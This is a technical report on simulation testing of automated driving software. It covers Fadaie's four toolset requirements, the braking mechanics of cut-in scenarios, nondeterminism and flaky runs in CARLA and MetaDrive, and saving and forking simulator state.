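# Simulation requirements for validating autonomous vehicle safety: controllability, parameterization, observability and reuse

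## The four requirements and the test they serve

Developers of automated vehicles test their software in simulation by connecting it to a simulated road with traffic and examining how it drives. Many dangerous situations are too rare to wait for on a real road and too risky to stage there, and it could take billions of miles of road driving alone to show that a vehicle is safer than a human driver. Regulators now expect simulated tests as well. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on automated driving, with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It requires manufacturers to demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026).

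A simulated run has little value as safety evidence unless engineers can set it up as intended (controllability), vary it (parameterization), tell whether it succeeded (observability) and use its parts again (reuse). *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) includes all four in a longer list, drawn from a survey of the companies then building self-driving cars.

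### The driving software

The driving software turns sensor data into commands for the vehicle. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes the five parts it usually has. Localization works out where the vehicle is from sensor data and a detailed map. Perception identifies traffic signs and obstacles in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Prediction estimates where those obstacles will move next. Planning uses all this and the destination to compute a short trajectory, and control converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, accelerator and brake. Fadaie divides the software in nearly the same way, but includes prediction in planning, and notes that the divisions vary slightly between companies.

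Engineers can test one of these components alone, for example by feeding altered camera images to the perception component. Such tests are easy to run in bulk, but Zhong and colleagues point out that they miss the interactions between components. A car that brakes too late may have detected the obstacle late, predicted its path wrongly or planned badly, and only a test of the whole chain shows whether these errors together cause a crash.

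### One run from start to verdict

In a cut-in, a slower car in the next lane moves in front of the ego vehicle, the simulated vehicle that the driving software controls. Cut-ins are common. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) counted 297 of them in 63 hours of driving data, almost five an hour. Dangerous ones are rarer. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) found 2,992 cut-ins in drone recordings of German motorways, but the recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions, so they had to shorten the distances in simulation to produce any.

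Testers describe such an event at several levels of detail. A functional scenario describes it in words. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018) presents the cut-in as a rough storyboard in which a car approaches in the left lane, overtakes the ego vehicle and changes lanes in front of it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range or a probability distribution, such as a closing speed between 2 and 15 m/s. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, and only a concrete scenario can be run.

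The choice of test scenarios depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. According to Fadaie, Waymo's domain covers geography, road type, speed range, weather, time of day and local traffic law. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping, has a much narrower domain, limited to speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Tests for that domain would include a cut-in but not a child running out from between parked cars.

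Suppose that in the concrete scenario the ego vehicle is travelling at 28 m/s, and the other car is travelling at 20 m/s and moves across when it is 12 m ahead. The simulator places both cars on the road and computes what the ego vehicle's sensors would register at that instant. The driving software processes this data as it would on a real road and outputs steering and braking commands. The simulator applies the commands to a model of the vehicle's mechanics, moves the other car, advances the clock and computes the next set of sensor data. In an NVIDIA system that Fadaie describes, this cycle repeats 30 times a second. At that rate, the gap shrinks by about 27 cm per cycle, and a half-second delay before braking lasts 15 cycles.

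This is a closed loop, because the software's actions change what it senses next. In an open loop, such as when engineers replay recorded data, those actions have no effect on the next input. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the next image still shows the recorded gap. Zhong and colleagues note that simulations built on recorded data quickly become unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves its original path.

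The run produces a trace. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence of pairs (q₀, s₀), (q₁, s₁), … (qₙ, sₙ), where q is the state of the ego vehicle at each step and s is the state of everything else that moves. The test case supplies q₀ and every s, and the driving software's response produces the remaining q values. A test oracle, the rule or program that decides whether a run passed, then checks the trace against each property of interest and returns "pass" or "fail" for each, so the same run can pass on collisions and fail on a traffic rule.

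Developers run this cycle in two main forms. With software in the loop, only the driving software is real, and it can run on any suitable server. With hardware in the loop, the software runs on the computer that will be installed in the car. NVIDIA's hardware-in-the-loop system uses one server to generate the sensor data and another to house the vehicle computer with its complete, unmodified software. The choice of form can matter a good deal when testing a cut-in, because part of the delay before braking is computing time, and a fast server may take less time than the car's own computer would.

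Some simulators also leave out camera perception. Fadaie reports that, at the time of his survey, Waymo and Uber did not render realistic images. Waymo's simulator gave the software a pedestrian's position directly instead of an image in which to detect the pedestrian. A cut-in test in such a simulator exercises prediction, planning and control, but does not show that the software would have detected the other car from camera images.

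### When a cut-in is survivable

Whether braking can prevent the collision is a matter of school mechanics. Let g be the gap when the slower car enters the lane, v the closing speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by v × t. The ego vehicle then brakes until it has lost its excess speed, which takes v/a seconds and uses up a further v²/(2a). It avoids the collision if

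g > v × t + v²/(2a).

For v = 8 m/s, t = 0.5 s and a = 6 m/s², the two terms are 4 m and 5.33 m, so the limit is 9.33 m. From a gap of 8 m, the ego vehicle would hit the other car at a closing speed of 4 m/s. The second term grows with the square of the speed, so at 16 m/s the limit is 29.33 m, more than three times the limit at 8 m/s.

UN Regulation No. 157 makes essentially the same formula a legal requirement for cut-ins. The system must avoid a crash if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed v, exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s. Multiplying by v gives the expression above with a reaction time of 0.35 s, so the limit is 8.13 m at 8 m/s. The time to collision is measured when the other car's front tire is 30 cm over the lane marking. The requirement applies only if that car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before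 that moment.

Each of these constants is open to dispute. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* uses the same braking limit for a human driver but a mean reaction time of 0.92 s, which would raise the limit to 12.69 m. Real brakes also need time to build up force. According to *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), a draft European rule from 2021 allowed for this by adding a term of half the build-up time. If the brakes take 0.6 s to reach full force, the limit rises from 9.33 m to 11.73 m. The same analysis calls the 30 cm threshold arbitrary, because everyday dangerous situations fall outside it and a system could recognize a cut-in well before that point.

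The formula helps testers avoid one kind of uninformative test. Even with no reaction time, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 5.33 m to slow by 8 m/s. If testers set the gap at 5 m and the ego vehicle crashes, they learn nothing about the driving software unless they expected it to swerve. Li and colleagues call such a result a false rejection and find that many test methods are prone to this because they search for extreme situations without first checking what the vehicle could physically do.

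Even when the gap is above the limit, the verdict can depend on the pass criterion. With a starting gap of 12 m and the values above, the ego vehicle stops closing in with 2.67 m to spare, but the time to collision falls to 0.94 s on the way. De Gelder and Op den Camp use several pass criteria, including "no collision" and a time to collision that stays above 1 s. This run meets the first of these but not the second.

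### Fadaie's list

Fadaie wrote for the aviation industry, which he thought had much to learn from carmakers about simulating vehicles in busy surroundings. A synopsis of his requirements is dated 4 December 2018, and the full paper followed in October 2019. The paper lists eleven characteristics of a robust toolset: data collection, controllability, extensibility, interfaces between components, parameterization, observability, usability together with simulation management, reusability of components and software, throughput, replay of real drives, and visualization of the vehicle's behavior.

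Fadaie drew his evidence largely from what companies had published about themselves in safety reports, product pages and press interviews. The list therefore records what leading developers around 2018 considered worth having. He did not measure whether tools with these characteristics find more faults, and he set no minimum values. On throughput, he wrote that one company's figures hardly apply to another. Several of the remaining seven characteristics overlap with the four. He says that saving and restarting a simulation is part of controlling it, and a component's reusability depends largely on good interfaces.

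He took his definitions of controllability and observability from Koopman and Wagner's *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018). Both terms were already used in software testing. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Controllability and Observability* traces them to Robert Binder, who in the 1990s defined them partly by how much work it takes to set up and run a test, and by how far the tester can make the system respond and verify the response. These definitions make both properties a matter of degree, which a checklist can obscure. The University of York also lists controllability and observability among the challenges in testing automated driving, alongside coverage and repeatability.

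**Controllability**, as Fadaie defines it, is the ability to specify a scenario's initial state and the workload, or inputs, that the system under test has to deal with. He adds that this takes a deterministic simulation, in which the same start and inputs always give the same run, and his synopsis includes the ability to "fork" a new run from one already under way. In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, controllability instead means a driver's ability to avert harm when something goes wrong. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, ask what value that sort of controllability should have in a fully autonomous vehicle. Fadaie's definition doesn't raise that question, but controllability in his sense is harder to achieve in a closed loop than it looks, because the tester sets the ego vehicle's speed only at the start and the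 driving software chooses it from then on. If the software slows by 2 m/s before the cut-in, the closing speed is 6 m/s, the limit drops to 6 m, and a 9 m gap that should have ended in a collision becomes an easy pass. The scenario therefore has to tie the other car's speed and the moment of its lane change to the ego vehicle's actual motion.

Fadaie uses **parameterization** to mean turning a single scenario into a thousand slight variations. The designer gives ranges for chosen quantities, or a strategy for sampling from them, and the toolset generates the runs. In his example, Waymo varied the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights for a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona. Varying only three quantities in the cut-in produces 3,640 concrete scenarios: gaps from 5 to 30 m in steps of 1 m, closing speeds from 2 to 15 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, and ten durations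 of the lane change.

**Observability** is the tester's ability to observe the state of the system to determine whether a test passed or failed. Positions and speeds are enough to establish that the 12 m run ended without a collision, but not whether the software braked for the other car or happened to be slowing down anyway. Koopman and Wagner therefore want points of observation inside the software. Resolution matters too. The documentation for Foretellix's *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario*, part of a commercial toolset, lists time to collision at the end of the lane change in steps of half a second. At 8 m/s, the step from 1.0 to 1.5 s covers gaps from 8 to 12 m, so it groups together runs on both sides of the 9.33 m limit.

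Fadaie mostly discusses **reuse** of code, including simulation features, subsystems, components and interfaces. He cites AirSim, Microsoft's open-source simulator, whose sensor models also work outside it. Scenarios and pass criteria are worth reusing too. He reports that Uber ran a representative set of road scenarios against every software release to catch any that the previous version had passed and the new one failed. The 3,640 cut-ins could serve the same purpose for years, provided that later users know the assumptions behind them. For example, for a heavier vehicle that brakes at only 4 m/s², the limit at 8 m/s is 12 m. Under the old criterion of 9.33 m, crashes that no braking could have prevented would count as software failures.

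## Making a simulated run repeatable

Setting the starting state and inputs of a run fixes everything that follows only if the simulation is deterministic. Suppose the ego vehicle crashes in a cut-in test, engineers change the braking code, and the next run ends without a crash. If the simulation is deterministic, only the new code can explain the difference. Otherwise, the second run may have avoided the crash by chance, and the fault may still be there. Engineers also need to reproduce a crash to find its cause, which is slow if the crash happens in only one run out of five.

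*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) compares a simulator to a factory that produces data. The simulator's precision is how closely repeated runs agree, and its accuracy is how closely they match the real world. A simulator that makes a car's brakes too strong can be perfectly repeatable and still inaccurate, and two repeatable simulators can give different results from each other.

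### What a repeatable run requires

Much of the research on this subject uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Its settings are a practical example of what a deterministic run requires.

Simulators use random numbers for traffic, weather and sensor noise. A pseudo-random generator computes these numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. CARLA's traffic manager, which controls the other road users, has offered a seeded deterministic mode since 2020. In this mode, a script produces exactly the same traffic every time as long as the conditions stay the same, according to CARLA's *What better way to round off the year than with the release* (2020). A large program may contain several generators, and forgetting to seed one leaves part of the run random. Isaac Lab, a toolkit for training simulated robots, has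 a function that seeds four generators at once (*Source code for isaaclab.utils.seed*).

The simulator also needs a fixed time step, the amount of simulated time between two updates. CARLA uses a variable step by default, and its *Synchrony and time-step* explains that each step then advances simulated time by as long as the server takes to compute it. CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* warns that such runs are not repeatable. If a step takes 50 ms on an idle machine and 80 ms on a busy one, a gap closing at 8 m/s shrinks by 40 cm on the idle machine and 64 cm on the busy one before the driving software receives new data.

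The step length affects the physics too. A simple method of computing motion holds the speed constant within each step, which overstates a car's braking distance. For a car that slows by 8 m/s, the excess is about 20 cm with steps of 0.05 s and 40 cm with steps of 0.1 s. A fixed step makes this error the same in every run but doesn't remove it. CARLA's examples use 0.05 s, and its documentation advises against steps longer than 0.1 s because the physics engine cannot handle them.

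The simulator and the driving software usually run as separate programs, so a repeatable run also requires coordinating their timing. In asynchronous mode, CARLA's default, the simulated world keeps moving while the software computes. If the software needs 60 ms to process an image in one run and 90 ms in the next, the braking command arrives 30 ms later and the gap has shrunk by another 24 cm. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* also explains that in synchronous mode, the simulator waits for a signal called a "tick" from the controlling program before it computes the next step. The traffic manager's deterministic mode works only with this setting. Synchronous mode is somewhat less realistic because the simulated world pauses while the software computes, so slow software no longer brakes late. Testers who want to include that delay have to add it to the simulation as a fixed or seeded quantity,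 or measure it on the real vehicle computer.

The last requirement is a fixed order of execution. A simulator divides its work into threads, sequences of instructions that can run side by side on several processor cores. If two simulated drivers draw from the same random generator and their order switches on a second run, each gets the other's number, even with the same seed. The strictest solution is to run one thread at a time. Chance and colleagues describe rr, a debugging tool first developed at Mozilla, which confines a program to a single core for this reason. A simulator that did the same would lose the speed of parallel computation.

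### Intended and unintended randomness

Some randomness belongs in a simulation. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) gives the examples of a simulated lidar that occasionally loses faint reflections and simulated drivers who choose among actions with probabilities taken from real traffic. A fixed seed makes this randomness repeatable, and a list of seeds gives the tester many different runs, each of which can be repeated.

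Unintended randomness comes from the way the simulator computes, and no seed controls it. One source is thread scheduling, because the operating system decides which thread runs when based partly on what else the machine is doing. On a heavily loaded machine, an interruption can delay a step or reduce the number of physics updates within it. Graphics processors are another source because they split a calculation among many cores that may finish in a different order each time. This can also affect the driving software. According to its documentation, PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, typically uses a nondeterministic method for one type of matrix multiplication on graphics processors unless the programmer switches on a deterministic alternative.

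Messages between programs can also arrive at different times. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes a small simulated rover that steers by camera. Its image-processing time varies with the load on the computer, and its messages are randomly delayed. The rover may therefore steer by slightly different images in two runs and follow different paths.

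The two kinds of randomness can overlap. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, noticed that CARLA and another simulator, BeamNG, add random noise to every camera frame. This noise is deliberate, since it imitates real cameras, but if the tester's seed doesn't control it, it changes the software's input from run to run, as unwanted variation does.

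Chance and colleagues argue that rounding, which is often blamed for differences between runs, makes a result inaccurate but not random. The same program, with the same hardware, settings and order of operations, makes the same rounding error every time. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, and the order of additions affects the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The result changes only if something else changes the order, such as a different compiler setting, parallel threads or a move from the main processor to a graphics processor.

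Osikowicz and colleagues nevertheless list floating-point arithmetic as a likely cause, and suspect that tiny errors in the positions of other vehicles grow until they change the outcome. Both explanations can be right, because scheduling changes the order of calculations and rounding then produces slightly different positions. In that case, fixing the order solves the problem, and there is no need to follow some programmers' advice to avoid floating-point numbers altogether.

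Chance and colleagues also discuss rarer causes. Radiation or faulty hardware can flip a single bit in memory, which matters over thousands of hours of simulation unless the memory corrects such errors. Pedestrians in CARLA find their way with a search algorithm that breaks ties between equally good routes the same way each time. However, an unnoticed change elsewhere in the software could alter the order in which the algorithm considers the routes, and so change the pedestrian's path.

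### How far apart repeated runs drift

Chance and colleagues measured the effect at a simulated T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6, using synchronous mode and a fixed step of 0.05 s. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints 10 cm apart, with no driving software, so every repetition should have been identical. The researchers ran each of six tests 1,000 times, with other programs running alongside to raise the processor load to as much as 95%. They recorded each road user's position every 0.1 s and calculated its standard deviation across the repetitions. They set a tolerance of 1 cm for the largest standard deviation at any moment.

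| Test | Any load, whole run | Load up to 75%, run cut at the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars, collision | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, collision | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The tolerance held in all six tests only when the load stayed at or below 75% and the researchers discarded everything after a collision. The 59 cm deviation occurred after a car had hit the pedestrian. In the same test, a second car not involved in the collision also began to stray about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend ending a run at the first impact. This loses little information if the only question is whether a collision happened, but it rules out studying secondary crashes.

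A standard deviation can hide rare outliers. In the group's early tests, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. If three runs are off by exactly 10 cm and the rest agree, the standard deviation is only about 0.55 cm, which is within the tolerance. The largest difference between any two runs would be a safer measure. Rare outliers also explain why the researchers used so many repetitions. If three runs in 1,000 deviate, a sample of 100 runs includes none of them 74% of the time.

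These measurements come from an old version of CARLA on a single computer. CARLA's code reference now lists a setting for deterministic collisions, which is off by default. But recent studies still find large differences between runs. Osikowicz and colleagues tested CARLA 0.9.15 with TransFuser++, driving software that uses a neural network to turn camera and lidar data into driving commands. Their scenarios came from Bench2Drive, a public set of 220 routes, each about 150 m long with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They ran each scenario ten times, counted violations of each safety rule, and classed the scenario as flaky if the counts differed between runs.

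By this definition, 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of these produced three or more different outcomes. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky even though every run fails. The share of scenarios that pass in some runs and fail in others may therefore be lower than 43.6%.

The group also tested MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a small neural network as the driver. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky over ten runs each. It is unclear how much of the difference between the two results is due to the simulators, because the driving software and scenarios also differed. An earlier study, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025), found 31.3% of 128 scenarios flaky in an older version of CARLA and none in MetaDrive.

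To find out where runs part ways, the researchers compared pairs of traces. A trace here is the sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, … of what the software observed and what it did at each step. For each matching pair of entries they computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. They then multiplied all the values together:

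S = ∏ (cosine similarity + 1) / 2.

In CARLA, the average of S fell below 10% within 12 seconds. Small differences between runs are enough to cause such a drop, because at 20 steps per second the product has 480 factors by then. If each pair of entries is 99.5% similar, the product is 9%. The measure detects small differences well but gives little indication of their size.

For MetaDrive, the researchers compared traces from 1,500 scenarios, rather than the 1,000 they used to count flaky ones. The average similarity was still 95.4% after 120 seconds, and only 71 scenarios (4.7%) diverged at all. That average is about what one would expect if similarity fell to almost zero in those 71 scenarios and the others remained identical.

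The first entry that differs shows where the divergence began. If it is an observation, the simulator caused the divergence, and if it is an action, the driving software did. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, or 0.15 s of simulated time. In MetaDrive, 58 of the 71 diverged at the first or second observation, and the driving software was the cause in only nine. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how the simulators set up a scenario. This is plausible, but the method finds only the first cause in each run. Fixing the setup could reveal other causes that are now hidden, including the scheduling effects that Chance and colleagues measured.

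The number of violations varied much more between runs for two safety rules than for the rest. Among the flaky CARLA scenarios, the standard deviation of this number across the ten runs averaged 0.32 for collisions with other vehicles and 0.47 for failures to keep up with traffic. The average was below 0.1 for every other rule. Some of the variation in collisions may come from the checking program, since this version of CARLA has a known fault in its collision detection.

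One of the least stable scenarios was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, which produced six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car changed lanes after pulling ahead of the ego vehicle, causing a severe crash that ended the drive. In another, the other car was still behind when it changed lanes, and the ego vehicle recovered from a milder collision and finished the route. The software and scenario file were the same in both runs, so the tester did not control the other car's position when it changed lanes, which is what matters most in a cut-in.

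### How many runs a failure needs

If a scenario fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a scenario has failed in 4 of 20 runs, so p is about 0.2. A single run would then miss the failure 80% of the time, and ten runs, the number Osikowicz and colleagues used, would miss it 10.7% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure needs at least 14 runs, which would miss it 4.4% of the time.

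The same calculation applies after a repair. A single pass is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the old software passed four times out of five. If the repair had no effect, fourteen passes in a row would happen only 4.4% of the time.

The estimate of p is uncertain. Four failures in 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44% for the true rate. The tester would need 49 runs if the rate were 6%, and 998 if the event were as rare as the outliers Chance and colleagues saw (three in 1,000).

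Running each of the 3,640 cut-ins from the earlier example 14 times makes 50,960 runs, which would take one machine 177 days at five minutes per run. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each as a first check, which would take at least 25 hours at the same speed. They advise more runs for any scenario that proves unstable.

### Flaky runs in automated search and debugging

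Developers often search for dangerous scenarios with a program that runs a scenario, scores how close the vehicle came to breaking a rule, and uses the score to choose the next scenario. If the same scenario scores differently from run to run, the program may drop a dangerous scenario or pursue a harmless one because of a single misleading score.

Amini and colleagues measured this instability in five combinations of simulator and driving software. They fixed the random seeds they could access, used synchronous mode and ran each test ten times. On the worst-affected rule, the verdict changed between runs in 6% of tests for Pylot, modular driving software in CARLA, 16% for CARLA's own autopilot and 40% for Transfuser, which uses a single neural network. For BeamNG's autopilot, the figure was 74% in traffic but only 1% on an empty one-lane road, so traffic and road complexity seem to matter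 a great deal. The researchers attribute Pylot's lower rate to its conventional controller, which may smooth out small errors from its neural networks, but they did not test this.

They then compared two versions of a random search. One ran each of 1,000 scenarios once, and the other ran each ten times and kept the worst score. With Pylot, single runs found 19 scenarios that violated the required distance to other vehicles, and ten runs found 66. With BeamNG's autopilot, single runs found 240 lane-keeping failures, and ten runs found 669. The reported gap for CARLA's autopilot is even wider, with no distance failures from single runs and 645 from ten, but this is hard to reconcile with the group's finding that the verdict changed in only 66 of 1,000 such tests.

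But the repeated search used ten times as many simulations. If single runs kept finding failures at the same rate, 10,000 of them spread over new scenarios would find about 190 failures with Pylot, far more than the 66 found by the repeated search. Reruns are therefore a poor way to find as many failures as possible, but they are useful when testers need to know whether a particular scenario is safe, since a single pass can easily mislead them. The experiment also doesn't show how much noise would misdirect a search guided by its scores, because the search it tested was random and didn't use them.

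To reduce reruns, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a scenario and its first score whether the result would vary. At least 89% of the tests they flagged were unstable, and they flagged at least 76% of all unstable tests. When the search repeated only flagged tests, it needed between 3,631 and 4,396 simulations for two of the combinations and 4,420 for the third, compared with 10,000 when it repeated every test. The scores it found were somewhat less extreme. The training data for each classifier came from 10,000 runs, and a classifier may not work for another simulator or other driving software, so a team saves simulations overall only after using the same classifier for a long time.

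Flaky runs also interfere with delta debugging, which shortens a failing test by removing parts of it and rerunning the rest. The tool leaves a part out if the test still fails without it, and puts it back otherwise. If a failure occurs in 20% of runs and the tool runs each shortened test only once, it would wrongly put back an unnecessary part 80% of the time.

Valle and colleagues replace the single run with a statistical comparison. They first group the original test's failures by type and select the most common. They then run each shortened test 30 times and check that it fails about as often as the original, and in a similar way. Because running every shortened test 30 times is slow, a faster method provisionally accepts a shortened test if one run reproduces the failure. It does the 30 runs only when a single run passes or when it has to confirm a result, and it goes back to an earlier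 version of the test if the failure has disappeared.

They tried the method on an elevator control system and on the camera-guided rover, which had to stay on three model racing circuits. In all cases, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals. With the faster version, the typical reproduction rate was 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third. The researchers suggest that random differences have less time to build up in a shorter test, so it is less likely to take a different course. The time savings were less consistent, and were statistically significant in only two of the six elevator scenarios and one of the three circuits. The study did not test cars, but a road test that fails late in a long drive poses the same problem. To start such a test in the middle, engineers need to restore every road user's position and speed at that point.

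### Remedies, and how much variation to accept

Chance and colleagues tried several Unreal engine settings meant to make its behavior more deterministic, and none made a significant difference. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation on a busy machine but did not eliminate it. Tying the simulator to one processor core gave only a 2% improvement. The most effective measure was keeping the load at or below 75%, but this leaves part of each machine idle, which conflicts with running as many tests as possible.

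Restarting the simulator is another option. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving software based on vision and language models, starts a fresh copy for every scenario so that traffic and control commands from one test cannot affect the next. Restarting adds startup time and does not prevent differences that arise during setup, which Osikowicz and colleagues found to be the most common. A simpler simulator such as MetaDrive avoids most of the variation, but it has no pedestrians or cyclists and cannot replace CARLA for many tests. Some commercial products, including rFpro, are fully deterministic, according to their makers.

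Testers can measure and report any variation that remains. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), whose CARLA results still varied with a fixed traffic seed, treats each run as one sample of the possible outcomes. It repeats tests under several seeds and gives a range for each result instead of a single value. More repetitions are more likely to catch rare failures but require more drives. One group of tests in *Beyond Infraction Scores* used three seeds, and three runs have about a 50% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 20% of runs. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports averages over nine evaluations of each driving model, which means 324 drives per model on a benchmark of 36 routes.

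Some variation between runs may also be acceptable. All 220 of the CARLA scenarios varied in their details, but 124 had the same number of violations in every run, so many verdicts do not require perfect repetition. Unstable results are also not always artifacts. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 unstable tests and found only one that was physically impossible, because the streets disappeared. In 28, the differences were within the range of normal driving, and in 11 a vehicle behaved erratically, for example by spinning on the spot. They advise against discarding unstable tests, since a crash in one run out of ten may reveal a real weakness in the software.

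How much variation is acceptable depends on the test. Chance and colleagues chose 1 cm because testers could not tell a collision from a near miss with a tolerance of 1 m, while a far smaller one would flag harmless computing errors. In the earlier cut-in example, the limit at a closing speed of 8 m/s is 9.33 m, and the nearest gaps in the test series are 9 m and 10 m. A variation of 1 cm in the gap changes neither verdict, but one of 35 cm can turn the crash at 9 m into a pass. This assumes that the software reacts the same way each time. A neural network may respond differently to a slightly different image, so testers who use one should also rerun the test to check that the verdict is stable.

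Variation from an overloaded computer is a poor substitute for variation on the road, because its size depends on what other programs are running and has no connection with how real drivers change lanes. To test how the software copes with slightly different gaps, testers can vary the gap deliberately and record the seed. If the simulator is deterministic, they can then repeat any run that fails.

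## Saving, replaying and forking a run

Fadaie describes a test in which the ego vehicle approaches an oncoming car and accelerates when it should brake. The engineer who notices this wants to go back to the moment just before the mistake, either to try corrected software or to see what would have happened if the ego vehicle had braked or steered left or right.

A simulator can return to that moment in two ways. It can save its complete state during the run and restore it later, or it can repeat the run from the start and stop at the right time. Repeating requires a deterministic simulation and takes longer. For 20 forks from the 50th second of a one-minute run, an engineer has to simulate 200 seconds (20 × 10) when restoring the state and 1,200 (20 × 60) when repeating the run. But repeating works even if nobody knows what the state consists of. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous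 Vehicles* (2019), the testing program chooses everything that would otherwise be random, so the list of its choices up to a given step determines the simulator's state at that step and can be stored instead of it.

### What a saved state has to contain

The saved file must include the physical state of the simulated world, with the position, speed and orientation of every road user, the weather, and the traffic lights and their timers. If the file contains a light's color but not its timer, a light that had one second of green left may stay green for another twenty when the run resumes.

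Simulated drivers also have internal states. A driver who has just decided to change lanes is still driving straight, and the decision exists only inside the driver model. If the saved state omits that decision, the restored driver decides again, and the cut-in the engineer wanted to study may not happen.

The snapshot must also include the state of each random number generator. If a generator restarts from its original seed at the 50th second, it repeats the numbers from the first second, so the sensor noise and the other drivers' choices differ from those in the original run.

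At any moment, some messages between the components of the driving software have been sent but not yet processed. If perception sends ten reports a second and the fork loses the latest one, the planner works with data that is 0.1 s older. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the gap shrinks by 80 cm in that time.

The driving software's memory is the hardest part to save. A tracking filter estimates another car's speed from a series of measured positions, but after a restart it has only one position. If the filter needs half a second to recover, a 12 m gap closing at 8 m/s shrinks to 8 m in that time. This is below the 9.33 m limit from the earlier cut-in example, so the fork ends in a crash that the software would have avoided with its memory intact.

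Many learned drivers have a memory that engineers cannot read. A recurrent neural network passes a hidden state from each step to the next. This state is a list of numbers that depends on everything the network has processed so far. Setting the numbers to zero makes the network behave as if the drive had just begun. A retrained version of the network can't use the numbers, because they are meaningful only to the network that produced them.

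One workaround is to warm up the software. The engineer feeds it the recorded sensor data from the seconds before the fork, ignores its commands, and closes the loop at the fork. This works if the software's state at the fork depends only on data from those seconds. If it needs to keep track of a pedestrian who disappeared behind a van 20 seconds before the fork, the warm-up has to start before the pedestrian disappeared.

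### What current simulators can save

SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, can save its state at chosen times or at regular intervals. SUMO's *SaveAndLoad* lists what the saved file leaves out. By default, the file omits the state of the random number generators, so a reloaded run differs from the original. An option includes this state and makes the file about 500 kilobytes larger, but a file saved this way on Windows will not load on Linux. Even with this option, the file lacks the internal state of the lane-change model and some car-following models, which is a serious gap for anyone testing cut-ins. It also lacks vehicles that have not yet set off, so the tester has to load them from the original input files.

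Settings outside the file can also make a reloaded run diverge. On SUMO's mailing list, hosted by Eclipse (2020), a developer explained that one user's run had diverged after reloading because the user had set a time step of 0.5 s only for the first run and the file did not contain the random generators. d'Almeida (2020) saved the state at every step, ran each copy 20 steps ahead, and reported that traffic generation seemed to restart. A colleague on the list who looked at the same case thought the traffic was fine. One way to check is to fork a run without changing anything and compare it with the original. If the simulator is otherwise deterministic, any difference means that something is missing from the saved state.

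CARLA's recorder replays the recorded movements of a run rather than restoring the simulation's full state. According to CARLA's *Recorder*, the file can hold positions, speeds, traffic-light timers and each vehicle's physical settings, and an hour with 100 vehicles takes about 200 megabytes. CARLA's *Recorder Binary File Format* also lists throttle, steering, brake and gear inputs. Neither document lists the simulated drivers' plans. Playback can start at any second and moves the vehicles along their recorded paths. When it ends, the autopilot takes over every vehicle and the pedestrians stop where they are.

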